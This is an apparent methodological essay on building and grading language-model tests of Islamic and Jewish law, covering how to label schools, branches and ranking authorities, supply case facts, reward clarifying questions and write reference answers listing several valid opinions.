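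A genuine quotation from an eminent Hanafi doesn't establish the Hanafi position. In his commentary on al-Bukhari's hadith collection, al-Ayni reports that all the authorities forbid pilgrims to enter the sacred state with an unspecified intention, such as intending whatever Zayd has intended. But the relied-upon Hanafi opinion permits it. Taqi Uthmani's explanation is that when jurists mention points of law in passing, in books on other subjects, they often depart from the preferred opinion.

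### Who inherits the 90,000

Hanafis have held three opinions about what a mufti should do when Abu Hanifa disagrees with both students. Ibn al-Mubarak thought the mufti must follow Abu Hanifa. Others let him choose. ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn endorse the third opinion, that a jurist qualified to weigh the evidence may choose, while anyone else must follow Abu Hanifa. Under that rule, an ordinary mufti would give the grandfather all 90,000, unless later jurists had preferred the students' view.

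The main later preference supports the same answer. Al-Sajawandi's *al-Sirajiyya*, the standard Hanafi manual of inheritance, attributes the grandfather's exclusion of the brother to Abu Hanifa and adds that "fatwa is given by it". That phrase ranks third on a fixed scale of seven grades of endorsement, where "the practice of the community is upon it" ranks first and "it is correct" ranks below third. So the reference answer for Hanafi law should be 90,000 for the grandfather and nothing for the brother. This answer is fairly firm, because the default and an explicit later preference agree. But it isn't a point of consensus, and a qualified jurist who found the students' evidence stronger could depart from it without leaving the school.

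Someone could apply the published rules carefully and still get 45,000. The tie-breakers include preferring Abu Hanifa to his two students, but also following Abu Hanifa on worship, Abu Yusuf on judicial matters and al-Shaybani on inheritance. Read literally, the inheritance rule gives the brother half the estate. It probably covers less than its wording suggests, because Hanafis usually state it for distant kin, such as a daughter's children, and neither a grandfather nor a full brother is in that class. A person or a model working from a summary of the rules would not know this. So the reference answer should come from a text that decides this exact case, and the rules should be used to check it.

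The answer of 45,000 is still Hanafi in one sense. Abu Yusuf reportedly said that he never contradicted Abu Hanifa except with a view that Abu Hanifa himself had once held. Al-Kawthari explains this by how Abu Hanifa taught. In one story, his students agree on an answer while he is away. He argues them out of it, then back into it, then persuades them of a third answer, and finally tells them that the first one he gave was right. If each student later kept a different position, every position would still have come from Abu Hanifa. A grader therefore shouldn't mark 45,000 as though a model had made it up, even if the question asks for the relied-upon opinion. The scoring rules should set how many marks a minority opinion deserves.

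### The other Sunni schools

To settle disputes within their school, later Shafi'is rely above all on two thirteenth-century jurists, al-Rafi'i and al-Nawawi, who sifted the school's accumulated opinions. When the two agree, their view is the school's position, and when they differ, al-Nawawi usually prevails. For points they left open, Shafi'is turn to two sixteenth-century commentators on al-Nawawi's *Minhaj*, Ibn Hajar al-Haytami and al-Ramli. These commentators also disagree on many details, and Shafi'is have no agreed rule for choosing between them. Shafi'is in Egypt have tended to follow al-Ramli, and those in Hadramawt, Yemen, to follow Ibn Hajar.

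This matters for existing tests. The authoritative Shafi'i books that Elmahjub and colleagues name include al-Shafi'i's own *al-Umm*, from the ninth century, and al-Mawardi's *al-Hawi al-Kabir*, from the eleventh. Both men died before al-Nawawi was born. An answer from *al-Umm* is a good guide to what al-Shafi'i wrote, and often to what Shafi'is now rely on. But somebody has to check, item by item, that Shafi'is do now rely on it before it can serve as a reference for "the Shafi'i school".

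Malikis look for the "well-known" opinion (*mashhur*), but they have disagreed about what makes an opinion well known. Most define it as the view that the largest number of jurists hold, while some define it as the view with the strongest evidence. If eight Maliki authorities hold one view and two hold another with stronger evidence, the first definition selects the view of the eight and the second selects the view of the two. In practice, a grader can avoid much of this difficulty by using Khalil's *Mukhtasar*, which was written to set out the opinions on which Malikis give fatwas. The difficulty remains where later commentators dispute Khalil's choice.

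The Hanbali school's founder had students who transmitted several different answers from him to the same question. In the fifteenth century, al-Mardawi went through these reports in *al-Insaf* and identified the school's position on each point. Elmahjub and colleagues list this book alongside Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*, which is more than two centuries older. Ibn Qudama often argues there for the view he finds most convincing, so if the two books differ, a tester who wants the school's relied-upon opinion has good reason to start with al-Mardawi.

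### Karo, Isserles and rice at Passover

Joseph Karo, who wrote the *Shulchan Arukh*, used a nearly mechanical method to decide the law. In the introduction to his earlier and longer work, the *Beit Yosef*, he said he would rely on three codifiers: Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel. When two of them agreed, he generally followed them. If one was silent and the other two disagreed, he looked for a majority among a further list of authorities.

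Moses Isserles, a rabbi in Kraków, had two objections to Karo's count. Alfasi and Maimonides both belonged to the Jewish world of North Africa and Spain, so the count could override the practice of the Jews of Germany and Poland. It also conflicted with a principle, accepted by many Ashkenazi authorities, that the law follows the later authorities because they decided with knowledge of the earlier ones' arguments. Asher was the latest of Karo's three, so this principle might well favor his ruling even where the other two outvoted him. Isserles added glosses to the *Shulchan Arukh* that record where Ashkenazi practice differs, and printers have published the two together since the sixteenth century. The same page may therefore contain two conflicting rulings, and a model can accurately quote the one that is wrong for the person asking.

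Rice at Passover is the most familiar example. The Torah forbids leaven during the festival, and only five kinds of grain, including wheat and barley, can become leaven in the legal sense. Karo permits rice and beans, which are not among the five. Isserles records an Ashkenazi custom of avoiding rice, beans and other foods grouped as legumes (*kitniyot*), and writes that people should keep to it. The question "May I eat rice at Passover according to halakha?" therefore has no single answer unless it names the branch. In ordinary cases, the answer is yes for a Sephardi who follows Karo and no for an Ashkenazi who follows Isserles. The two rabbis agree about which grains can become leaven, but differ on rice because one community took on an additional custom.

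Naming the branch doesn't settle every question about legumes, though. Peanuts came from the Americas and reached Ashkenazi communities long after the custom had formed. Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, held that the custom did not cover peanuts except where people customarily avoided them, while other Ashkenazi authorities forbade them. A question about peanuts therefore needs a more specific label than "Ashkenazi", just as a question about rice needs a more specific one than "halakha".

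When the authorities remain divided, Jewish law has rules for acting under doubt. They require strictness if the possible prohibition comes from the Torah and allow leniency if it comes from the rabbis. In a dispute about money, the person claiming it has to prove his case. These rules can let a grader check an answer without resolving the underlying dispute. For example, if two authorities of equal weight disagree about a rabbinic prohibition, she can pass the lenient answer. She still needs to know whether the prohibition is biblical or rabbinic, and sometimes the authorities disagree about that too.

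### Where the rules run out

The Hanafi rules are the most detailed of these, but even they do not always give a unique result. For example, in ‘Uthmānī and Ibn ‘Abidīn's table of the scale of endorsements, "upon it is the fatwa" ranks above "fatwa is given by it", but their worked examples on the following pages reverse the order. If two jurists endorsed different positions, one using each phrase, a reader would rank them differently depending on which page she had read.

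A related dispute arises when one jurist calls a view "correct" and another calls the opposite view "more correct". Ibn Abd al-Razzaq thought "more correct" was the stronger endorsement, as ordinary grammar suggests. Biri reported an argument that "correct" is stronger, because it implies that rival views are incorrect, whereas "more correct" allows that they may be correct too. Both arguments are sensible, and a grader would have to choose between them before deciding which view to accept.

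Conflicts among the tie-breakers are harder to avoid because the school has so many tie-breakers. Besides following the ranking of jurists and books, the mufti should prefer the view of the majority, the view that suits the times, the view that benefits the poor in matters of alms, and the view that prohibits over the view that permits. These can easily support opposite answers to a single question. Taqi Uthmani recognizes this and leaves it to the mufti to work out which matters most. If none of the tie-breakers helps, the final rule lets him adopt the view to which his heart testifies, provided he is not following his desires. Two muftis could apply this rule faithfully and give opposite answers, and a reward that accepts only one of them would teach the model something that isn't part of Hanafi law.

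Later authorities also disagree about how to read the books on which the rules depend. Ibn Abidin thought that al-Haskafi's *al-Durr al-Mukhtar* was too condensed for a mufti to use on its own, and that it sometimes preferred opinions from outside the school. Al-Tahtawi, who also wrote a commentary on it, denied that its brevity caused confusion. Al-Marjani praised the early manuals but distrusted the later ones as a class because they lacked evidence and chains of transmission. Al-Kasani never explained how he arranged the opinions in his *Bada'i al-Sana'i*. Taqi Uthmani concludes from reading it that al-Kasani usually put the preferred view first, but Ibn Abidin groups the book with those that give the evidence for the preferred view last. Graders who infer al-Kasani's preference from the order of opinions in a chapter might therefore disagree because they learned different conventions.

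The correct answer can also change over time. *On reading two epistles* describes how Ibn Abidin accepted Ottoman government registers as legal proof, departing from classical Hanafi doctrine and from Ibn Nujaym, a leading Hanafi of the sixteenth century. The question "Can a government register prove that this land is an endowment?" therefore has different answers in the Hanafi law of 1550 and that of 1827. Ibn Abidin accepted the registers partly because officials copied and sealed them in a way that protected them from forgery. Local facts of this kind, including custom, belong in the question, but the label still has to specify whose judgment about them counts. On modern fatwas, Khan likewise tells Hanafis to follow the qualified scholars of their own time and place.

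### A full label

A tester can avoid many of these problems by replacing the school's name with a five-part label: school, branch, ranking authority, period and region. The ranking authority is the jurist or book whose choice prevails when others in the branch disagree. The period is the time for which the tester is describing the law, and the region identifies the community whose practice and books count. The table fills in the label for the two main examples, with both branches for the second.

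| Part of the label | The estate of 90,000 | Rice at Passover, first label | Rice at Passover, second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Hanafi | Halakha | Halakha |
| Branch | None needed | Sephardi | Ashkenazi |
| Ranking authority | Ibn Abidin's rules, with *al-Sirajiyya* for inheritance | Karo | Isserles |
| Period | Early nineteenth century | Sixteenth century | Sixteenth century |
| Region | Ottoman Syria | Ottoman Palestine | Poland |
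| Answer | Grandfather 90,000, brother nothing | Permitted | Not permitted |

Naming the ranking authority often does the most to settle a school's internal disputes. For example, "Shafi'i, following al-Ramli" is clearer than "Shafi'i, Egypt", which only suggests al-Ramli. The authority may have to vary with the subject, because Hanafis consult different books for different areas of law. Khan lists al-Shurunbulali's *Nur al-Idah* for worship and the *Majalla*, the Ottoman civil code, for commercial transactions.

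Not every question needs all five parts. FiqhQA's Hanafi answer on the absent funeral would probably be the same with Ibn Abidin or al-Quduri as the ranking authority, so naming one would only make the question longer. To decide which parts to include, a tester can change one at a time and ask an expert whether the answer changes. If it does, that part should appear in the question the model sees, not only in the grader's instructions. Otherwise the model loses marks when its answer follows different Hanafis from the ones the tester had in mind.

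More detail makes a question easier to check but the result less informative. At the extreme, a tester could ask what *al-Sirajiyya* gives as the brother's share. Any careful reader could grade the answer, but a good score would mainly show that the model can reproduce that book's rulings. It would show much less about whether the model can tell a Hanafi in Karachi or Istanbul what his school relies on, because he has probably never chosen a ranking authority and would not name one in his question. Most of the time he needs the model to complete the label and to detect when two reasonable ways of doing so would divide the estate differently.

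Even the full label omits the office of the person answering. *On reading two epistles* quotes Calder's translation of the poem, in which Ibn Abidin allows a mufti of known skill to rely on a weak opinion, and makes a further exception for necessity. He does not allow a judge to do so, because the judges of his time were appointed on condition that they follow the school's established rules. So a weak opinion could be acceptable in a mufti's reply but void in a judge's decision, even when the facts and the five-part label are the same.

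## Writing questions that contain the facts a ruling depends on

A full label identifies whose law applies, but the ruling may also depend on facts about the case. Suppose somebody asks, "A dairy spoon fell into my pot of meat. According to Isserles, may we eat the meat?" Even a rabbi who knows Isserles's glosses thoroughly can't answer without knowing when the spoon was last used and how much of it went into the food. A question that omits such facts is underspecified. Two graders who assume different facts may disagree about the answer even if they agree about every rule.

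Underspecified questions are common in tests of all kinds. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to find them in several well-known benchmarks, where they made up from about 16 percent to over 50 percent of the questions. The title is one of them, and it doesn't specify the championship, the year, or what counts as rich. When the researchers added the missing details and kept the reference answers the same, models scored better, so the faulty questions had made them seem less knowledgeable than they were. Atif and colleagues also had to reword some FiqhQA questions by hand, particularly where the original wording allowed overly broad answers.

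In religious law, the missing fact is usually a local custom, a circumstance of the case, or something about the person asking.

### Custom, circumstance and the questioner

In a passage quoted in *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, the thirteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Qarafi tells muftis to ask a visitor from another region about the customs there and to rule by those, not by the customs of their own land or by what their books record. *The importance of considering custom (URF-ADAT) in issuing fatwa (IFTA’)* (2017) discusses the same requirement in Ibn Abidin's manual, that a mufti must know the custom of his people and place.

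The drafters of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code, explained in their report how custom can change a ruling while the law behind it stays the same. IDF's *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English translation on an Israeli army website, includes the report. Early jurists held that someone buying a house need inspect only one room, because builders made every room to a standard pattern. Later jurists said he must inspect them all, because builders had begun to make rooms that differed. In both periods, the law required the buyer to know enough about what he was buying. The question "Must a buyer inspect every room?" therefore has no reference answer until it describes how local builders make houses.

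Article 39 of the code generalizes this into the maxim that rulings change with the times. IslamWay's *Is it correct to think that fatwas may vary* quotes a commentary on the code that restricts the maxim to rulings based on custom and excludes those derived from the law's own evidence, such as the punishment for murder. Brown, in *How Much Does Islamic Law Change When Customs Change?*, investigated a saying about custom attributed to Abu Yusuf and could find it only in Ali Haydar's commentary. Abu Yusuf's actual statement was less categorical. In discussing whether people trade certain goods by weight or by volume, he contrasted matters of custom with what a proof text specifies. So a question writer should ask an expert whether a ruling rests on custom before adding any custom to the question.

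Custom also affects what words mean. Al-Nawawi's manual for muftis, translated as *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* (2019), does not let a mufti rule on oaths or similar matters of wording unless he comes from the speaker's locality or knows its expressions as well as someone who does. A test question about an oath should therefore give the exact words and say what people in the speaker's locality mean by them.

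Jewish law has long recognized local custom too. The Mishnah, the oldest part of the Talmud, describes towns where people work on the morning before Passover and towns where they do not. Someone who travels from one to the other takes on the strict customs of both, so a question about a traveler has to name the town he left and the town he reached.

Circumstances matter most when they excuse something. The Majalla includes the maxims that hardship brings ease, that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, and that the permission extends only as far as the necessity. A question about eating forbidden meat to survive therefore has to specify whether the man has other food, and perhaps how much he ate. In halakha, Isserles sometimes allows people to rely on a lenient opinion only in cases of great financial loss or pressing need, so a rabbi asked about a pot of food that may not be kosher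 may have to ask whether it is one family's supper or the food for a wedding.

Halakha also distinguishes what is allowed beforehand (*lechatchila*) from what is accepted afterwards (*bedieved*). *Semicha-Basar Bechalav-Chapter 93*, part of a course for rabbinical students, forbids cooking dairy food in a meat pot even if the pot is clean and nobody has used it for more than a day. If someone has already done it, the food may still be permitted. The answer can therefore reverse depending on whether the food has already been cooked, and a model that misreads this detail will be wrong even if it knows both rules.

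The third kind of fact concerns the questioner. For cases where chicken falls into hot milk and there is too little milk to cancel its taste, Hidabroot, a Jewish outreach organization, describes adding more milk as a remedy, but tells Ashkenazi readers that this is not permitted and they must throw the milk away. In Malaysia, a pilgrim's home state can matter. *Towards a Sharīʿah-Compliant Framework for AI-Supported Fatwa in Malaysian Hajj Management* (Ab Razak, Nasrul and Abbas, 2026) explains that an officially published state fatwa can bind people in that state, while national resolutions are only advisory unless a state adopts them. The paper proposes that an AI adviser start from the Shafi'i position as published in the user's own state and refer difficult cases to a mufti.

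Test-makers can mistake a question with a missing fact for a hard one. In its annotation guidelines, *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) gives a difficulty of 3 to the question of whether someone who touched their spouse and then prayed had lost the ritual purity that prayer requires. Under these guidelines, underspecified questions often deserve a higher rating if they need many qualifications. But in Hanbali law the usual answer depends on whether the touch was with desire, a fact the question omits. A model's "no" may rest on the assumption that the touch was without desire, and a higher difficulty rating would not reveal that.

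### A dairy spoon in a pot of meat

The Torah's ban on cooking meat with milk extends to utensils, because a spoon absorbs the taste of hot food and releases it into the next hot food it touches. After 24 hours the absorbed taste has spoiled and normally doesn't make other food forbidden. If the food is at least sixty times the volume of the part of the spoon that went into it, the taste is too diluted to matter.

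Sefaria's *דין התוחב כף חולבת בקדרה של בשר*, the chapter of the *Shulchan Arukh* on putting a dairy spoon into a pot of meat, with Isserles's glosses, gives enough detail for a decision tree. This example assumes that the spoon fell in once, the meat was in the pot it cooked in, and the food contained nothing sharp, such as onion.

1. Did anyone use the spoon with hot dairy food in the last 24 hours? If not, the meat and the pot are permitted.
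2. If so, is the food at least sixty times the volume of the part of the spoon that went in? If it is, the meat and the pot are permitted. If it isn't, both are forbidden.

With 3,000 ml of food, the dividing line is 50 ml of spoon.

| Hot dairy use in the last 24 hours | Part of the spoon in the food | Food divided by spoon | Meat and pot | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 or 60 ml | 75 or 50 | Permitted | Not for meat or milk, but food it touches afterwards stays permitted |
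| Yes | 40 ml | 75 | Permitted | Not for meat or milk, and can forbid food if it goes in again that day |
| Yes | 60 ml | 50 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The meat is forbidden only if both facts count against it. A question that includes the fact that 40 ml went in already determines whether the family may eat, so the time of the last use makes no difference. The volume makes no difference if the spoon is described as having been in a drawer for three days. But if the cook also asks what happens if the spoon falls into another pot that evening, the time of the last use matters even at 40 ml. Whether a fact is missing depends on what else the question contains and on what is being asked.

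The first step shows how easily a question can omit a condition. The English translation in that chapter says the spoon was used within 24 hours. Isserles's Hebrew adds that it was used in a primary vessel, the one in which the food cooked, and the translation in Sefaria's *Kitchen Disasters* keeps this condition. A question writer with only the shorter translation might describe a spoon that stirred cold yogurt at breakfast and set "forbidden" as the reference answer.

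Other facts can also change the ruling. If the meat was already in a bowl, Hidabroot says it stays permitted even without sixty times the volume. If the food was sharp, the 24-hour limit may not help. If the spoon went in twice before anyone noticed, Karo requires twice the usual quantity, which is 4,800 ml for 40 ml of spoon, while Isserles records the custom of requiring it only once. The same 3,000 ml pot is then forbidden under Karo and permitted under Isserles, so the answer now depends on the branch label, which it did not before.

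Under a minority view, a metal spoon counts in full, because heating one part heats the whole. If only 40 ml of a 60 ml spoon went in, this view puts the ratio at 50, so the meat is forbidden. Isserles rejects this view and says that custom follows the other opinion. If two graders disagree here, they disagree about the law, and adding details about the spoon to the question will not resolve it.

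A fact the questioner doesn't know is different from one she left out. Karo rules that if a dairy knife cut hot meat and the person doesn't know whether the knife was used that day, scraping the cut surface is enough. The Majalla has similar presumptions. If two business partners dispute whether there was a profit, the one who supplied the capital has to prove that there was. So a question may be complete if it includes "I can't remember when I last used the knife", but it is missing a fact if it doesn't mention the last use at all. The test should make clear whether the questioner doesn't know the fact or left it out.

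*Taaruvos of Basar Bechalav*, from the same course, says that ordained rabbis have traditionally handled such mixtures because there are so many scenarios. A writer can't include every fact, but an expert can tell her which ones would change the answer. To test a fact, she can write two versions of the question that differ only in that fact and ask the expert to answer both. If the answers are the same, the question doesn't need that fact.

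### Supplying the facts

When the answer to a question depends on details it leaves out, al-Nawawi says the best and safest course is for the mufti to ask the questioner, if he is present. The mufti may also answer only the version he knows to be the man's real situation, adding that the ruling applies if those are the facts, or he may give a ruling for each version. Test-makers can similarly add the missing details to the question, accept a conditional answer, or give the model credit for asking.

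Scoring is simplest when the question includes every fact the ruling depends on. For example, a question might say that a spoon used in hot milk that morning was dipped into 3,000 ml of stew, and that the dipped part has a volume of 40 ml. The grader then compares the model's answer with one reference, "permitted". But the question writer has already done part of a rabbi's work by deciding which facts matter, which real users often can't do. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yang and colleagues gave models underspecified prompts. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models assumed values for the missing facts without saying so and answered. A model that often does this could still get full marks on a test whose questions supply every fact.

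Adding irrelevant facts makes such a test more realistic. *PLawBench* (2026) tests legal consultation using simulated clients, written by legal experts, who bring up misleading side stories and hide important evidence. A spoon question could mention that the spoon was a wedding present and that the stew had been cooking for two hours, so the model would have to pick out the relevant facts.

Rewriting can change a question's emotional tone as well as its facts. Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*, took sensitive questions about Islam from Reddit and made neutral versions without personal disclosures or emotional language. Accuracy, as rated by a model judge, rose from 68 to 80 percent, although the judge still flagged 65 percent of the answers to neutral versions as needing improvement. Experts who compared a subset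 without knowing about the rewriting saw only marginal gains. Scores on neutral questions may therefore overstate how well a model answers distressed people.

Personal details can also affect a ruling. One person in the study asked ChatGPT whether God could love someone with urinary incontinence, and how to stay pure enough to pray. An editor could remove the distress from this question without changing the ruling, but she has to keep the incontinence, because jurists have special purity rules for people who have it.

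### Accepting a conditional answer

A test-maker can instead leave the question incomplete and accept an answer that covers the possibilities. For the spoon, a good answer would be: "If you haven't used it with hot dairy food in the last day, or if the food is sixty times the part that went in, you may eat the meat. Otherwise you may not." The grader can check an answer against the table's three rows and give a point for each correct result. The answer "permitted unless you used the spoon with hot dairy food in the last day" would earn two points, because it wrongly forbids the meat in the second row.

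Counting rows treats all errors as equally serious, which they probably aren't. Someone who follows an answer that wrongly permits forbidden meat breaks a law, whereas an answer that wrongly forbids meat only wastes a meal. An insider grader may want to weight the rows differently.

*SAHM* (2026), a test that includes fatwas on finance, uses a ten-point scale that suits conditional answers fairly well. Up to four points are for stating the central ruling with its main justification, and the judge is told to prioritize required conditions and exceptions. Up to two points are for accuracy, and an invented requirement counts against the answer. Without that penalty, a model could pile up conditions to raise its chance of including the right ones. A reply that only says "it depends, ask a rabbi" should earn none of the four points for the ruling, though it could still earn a few for being clear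 and containing no misstatements.

Users can easily miss conditions that an answer omits. In a case Alam and colleagues describe, a user asked whether one may pray after the dawn prayer and rated the answer accurate and thorough. The expert reviewers noticed that it did not mention the 15 to 20 minutes around sunrise when voluntary prayer is prohibited. A reference answer of "yes" would have omitted this too, so a judge can check for such conditions only if the reference answer includes them.

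Conditional answers don't always help the person asking. The cook may not know how to measure a spoon's volume, and five relevant facts can produce 32 combinations even if each has only two possible values. Al-Nawawi reports a different objection from Abu al-Hasan, a Maliki, and others, who disliked setting out every version because it teaches immoral people. Presumably they meant that questioners could see which facts lead to the ruling they want and then claim those facts. This hardly matters for the spoon, since the cook would mostly be deceiving herself, but a false claim about an oath or a divorce may harm someone else.

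### Rewarding the right question

Asking the questioner for the missing facts avoids the long list, and al-Nawawi prefers it. But tests designed for single answers may penalize it. Elmahjub and colleagues give a model 2 for a full answer, 1 for a partial one, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining to answer. They have no separate grade for a clarifying question such as "When did you last use the spoon?", so a judge who counted it as declining would give it −1, a lower score than a made-up ruling would get.

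To score clarifying questions properly, testers need a simulated user who has the missing facts. The model asks, the simulated user replies, and the grader compares the final answer with the reference for those facts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) scores ambiguous questions this way, checking answers for contradictions and omissions and giving some credit for correct detail beyond the reference.

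Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no direct credit for a good question, so some researchers reward the questions as well. *When and What to Ask* (2026) uses a list of the facts that a user's question omits. For the spoon there would be two, the last hot use and the volumes. Before the last turn, the model would get these rewards:

- 1.0 for a question that covers both facts
- 0.8 for a question that covers one of them
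- −0.8 for a question that covers neither, such as whether the spoon was a present
- −2.0 for answering before it has asked

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1.0, a wrong one −1.0, and yet another question −2.0.

These point values discourage both guessing and endless asking, but they fit religious law imperfectly. The model scores highest by asking about both facts at once, even though a reply of "three days ago" to the first question would have made the second unnecessary. A judge would also probably count a correct conditional answer as premature, so the model would lose two points for something al-Nawawi allows.

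*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures whether the user's reply to a question helped. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply "three days ago" raised the probability of "permitted" from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward would be log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. Nobody has to list the missing facts in advance, but the method works only if the reference model can connect the reply to the ruling. If that model hasn't learned the 24-hour rule, the reply won't change its estimate, and even the best question will get a reward of zero.

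Rewarding a question simply for producing a lot of information would also be a mistake. *CLEAT* (2026) proves this with a small example. A model has to guess the result of a fair coin flip, and it can ask either about the coin or about an unrelated variable with K equally likely values, where K is greater than 2. The unrelated variable carries more information (log K against log 2), but learning it leaves the chance of a correct guess at one half, while asking about the coin raises it to one. In the kitchen, the stew recipe is like the unrelated variable because the cook could describe it at length, but her answer usually would not change the ruling.

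The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that effective clarifying questions must be relevant to the task and realistic for users to answer. "What volume of the spoon was submerged?" is relevant, but "Was it a teaspoon or a ladle, and how full was the pot?" would often get a more reliable reply. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that offers options with each question about a missing fact. Options make answering easier, but they raise Abu al-Hasan's worry again because they can show users what to claim.

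Tests of legal consultation suggest that asking for missing facts is a separate skill. In *DLawBench* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 scored 0.766 for including relevant facts in its final memo but only 0.360 for asking follow-up and verification questions. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of Chinese civil-law advice, instructs models to ask for missing information and allows up to two requests. A model passes a consultation if at least one request is relevant and answerable. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, did worse at this than most general models, even though it was relatively good at noticing omissions. Neither test covers religious law, but a model that can recite religious rules could also fail to ask for the facts a ruling depends on.

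Models can also ask when they don't need to. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where the task is to work out what a speaker is referring to, an ordinary instruction-following model got 78.2 percent of answers right, against 79.2 percent for a method that never asked. After a deduction for its questions, the model's reward was 0.486, against 0.584 for the other method. Training can also make a model ask too little. In one training run, a model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three. A model with that habit would ask the cook about the last 24 hours, be told "yes, this morning", and guess the volume. A test should therefore include cases that need no clarifying questions, cases that need one, and cases that need two.

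### Measuring how much of a dispute was missing facts

Test-makers can check for underspecification before testing any model by giving expert graders the bare question, then the completed one, and comparing how far the graders agree. Suppose ten rabbis answer the bare spoon question, and six say "permitted" and four "forbidden". Of the 45 possible pairs of rabbis, 24 disagree. After the test-makers add the time of last use and the volumes, nine say "permitted" and one "forbidden", so only nine pairs disagree. The missing facts apparently accounted for 15 of the 24 disagreements. A real study would use a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

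*Why They Link* (2026) tried something similar with people who labeled the purpose of links in social media posts. Five workers relabeled two posts after seeing more of the surrounding conversation. The researchers concluded that context made the labels more accurate, but the workers split three to two on one post and four to one on the other. Although two posts are too few to estimate an effect, they show that added context doesn't always produce agreement.

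Agreement may also rise because the graders thought harder the second time or because the added wording hinted at the answer. Testers can control for this by giving another group a second version that adds only irrelevant details and seeing whether agreement rises there too. Disagreement can also come from the grading instructions, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates from ambiguity in the item. If one rabbi says "forbidden" about the spoon and another says "permitted" about the meat, they need clearer instructions rather than more facts.

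The test can also miss a gap. Ten graders from one city may agree on the bare question because they all assume that city's custom, so adding the custom to the question will not change their agreement. The visitor al-Qarafi described would then get a unanimous wrong answer. Asking graders to write down what they assumed would expose some of these cases, and recruiting graders from several places would expose more.

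Adding facts sometimes reduces agreement. Ten rabbis told only that a spoon fell into a large pot might all say "permitted". If they were told that 40 ml of the spoon went into 3,000 ml of food twice before anyone noticed, those who follow Karo would say "forbidden" and those who follow Isserles would say "permitted". The fuller question is still better because it reveals a dispute that the shorter one hid. The remaining step is to name the authority.

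## Preparing reference answers when several opinions are valid

Naming an authority often reduces a question to one answer. The label can also specify a period of the authority's teaching, as in one item from *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition. The question is what leading Shafi'i scholars derived from al-Shafi'i's later doctrine about a statement or act of one of the Prophet's companions in a purely devotional matter, where analogy has no place. Without the word "later", an answer based on his earlier teaching might also deserve the mark.

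Testers can't always narrow a question this far, and sometimes they shouldn't. Someone who asks whether Hanafis let a brother share an estate with a grandfather may want to hear both opinions. The test then needs a set-valued reference, which lists every opinion the school accepts and the standing of each. Before writing one, testers have to know what it means for a school to accept an opinion, because acceptance doesn't always mean believing the opinion is true.

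### What makes an opinion valid

Muslim legal theorists discussed this under the question "Is every mujtahid correct?" A mujtahid is a jurist qualified to derive law from the sources himself. *Ijtihad* (Namazi, 2009) describes two camps. The *mukhatti'a* hold that a qualified jurist can be wrong. In their view, when two jurists give contradictory rulings, at most one is right, and God excuses a jurist who errs and even rewards his effort. The *musawwiba* hold that every qualified jurist is right.

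On the first view, a jurist is like a traveler who can't tell which way Mecca lies. Only one direction is right, but the traveler has to pray in the direction he judges best, and he has done his duty even if he judged wrongly. On the second view, God has not fixed a ruling on an open legal question in advance, so a jurist who reasons properly cannot be wrong.

Namazi, writing in a Shi'i journal, places Shi'i scholars in the first camp and most Sunni scholars in the second. His classification of the Sunnis should be treated with caution, because Sunni theorists argued on both sides and some who used the slogan "every mujtahid is correct" did not hold the full doctrine. Jurists also disagreed about which matters the question covered. *Is Every Mujtahid Correct?* (Anchassi and Gleave, 2024) presents a discussion by the jurist Mirza al-Qummi (d. 1816) that extends to the fate in the hereafter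 of people with incorrect theological beliefs.

In law, both camps limit the dispute to qualified jurists and to questions that the revealed texts leave open, and both hold that someone who knowingly contradicts a consensus is wrong. Test-makers can therefore count an opinion as valid if a qualified jurist reached it on an open question and the school still recognizes it. They can use this definition without joining either camp. For the estate of 90,000, members of both camps could list the same valid answers, Abu Hanifa's and his students', and would disagree only about whether both are true.

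An answer can inadvertently take a side in this dispute. If it lists the two opinions and adds that both are equally correct before God, it asserts the *musawwiba* doctrine, and a grader from the other camp could reasonably object. Abdelaal and colleagues come close to this when they write that the four Sunni schools are "recognised as equally valid". That is a fair description of how Sunnis treat each other's schools, but it doesn't mean that a Hanafi thinks the Shafi'i ruling on the absent funeral is true.

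The Talmud discusses the same problem at Eruvin 13b. The House of Shammai and the House of Hillel, two early groups of rabbis, argued for three years, each claiming that the law followed its own view. A heavenly voice then declared that "these and these are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the House of Hillel. So Shammai's opinion counts as God's word, but a Jew who acts on it has generally not followed the law. The reference answer has to record both facts. An answer that gives only Shammai's view is incomplete if the question is what the early rabbis held, and wrong if the question is what to do.

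The Talmud explains that Hillel's side won because they were kind and modest, taught their opponents' opinions along with their own, and even mentioned the opponents' opinions first. A test that gives credit only for the winning ruling would give no credit for including the opposing opinions.

### Keeping only questions with one answer

The simplest way to handle disputed questions is to leave them out. IslamicFaithQA, the test in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short reference answer. The paper acknowledges that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, and leaves grading disputed cases to later work. This restriction is reasonable for a test meant mainly to catch invented answers, but it only works if someone removes the disputed questions.

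The researchers describe no step for preparing reference answers when several opinions are valid. They took questions from existing datasets, kept the hardest ones where the dataset rated difficulty, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as short questions with short answers. People then checked a subset, but only for difficulty and topic. Hard questions of religious law are often hard because authorities disagree, so keeping the hardest may have raised the share of disputed questions.

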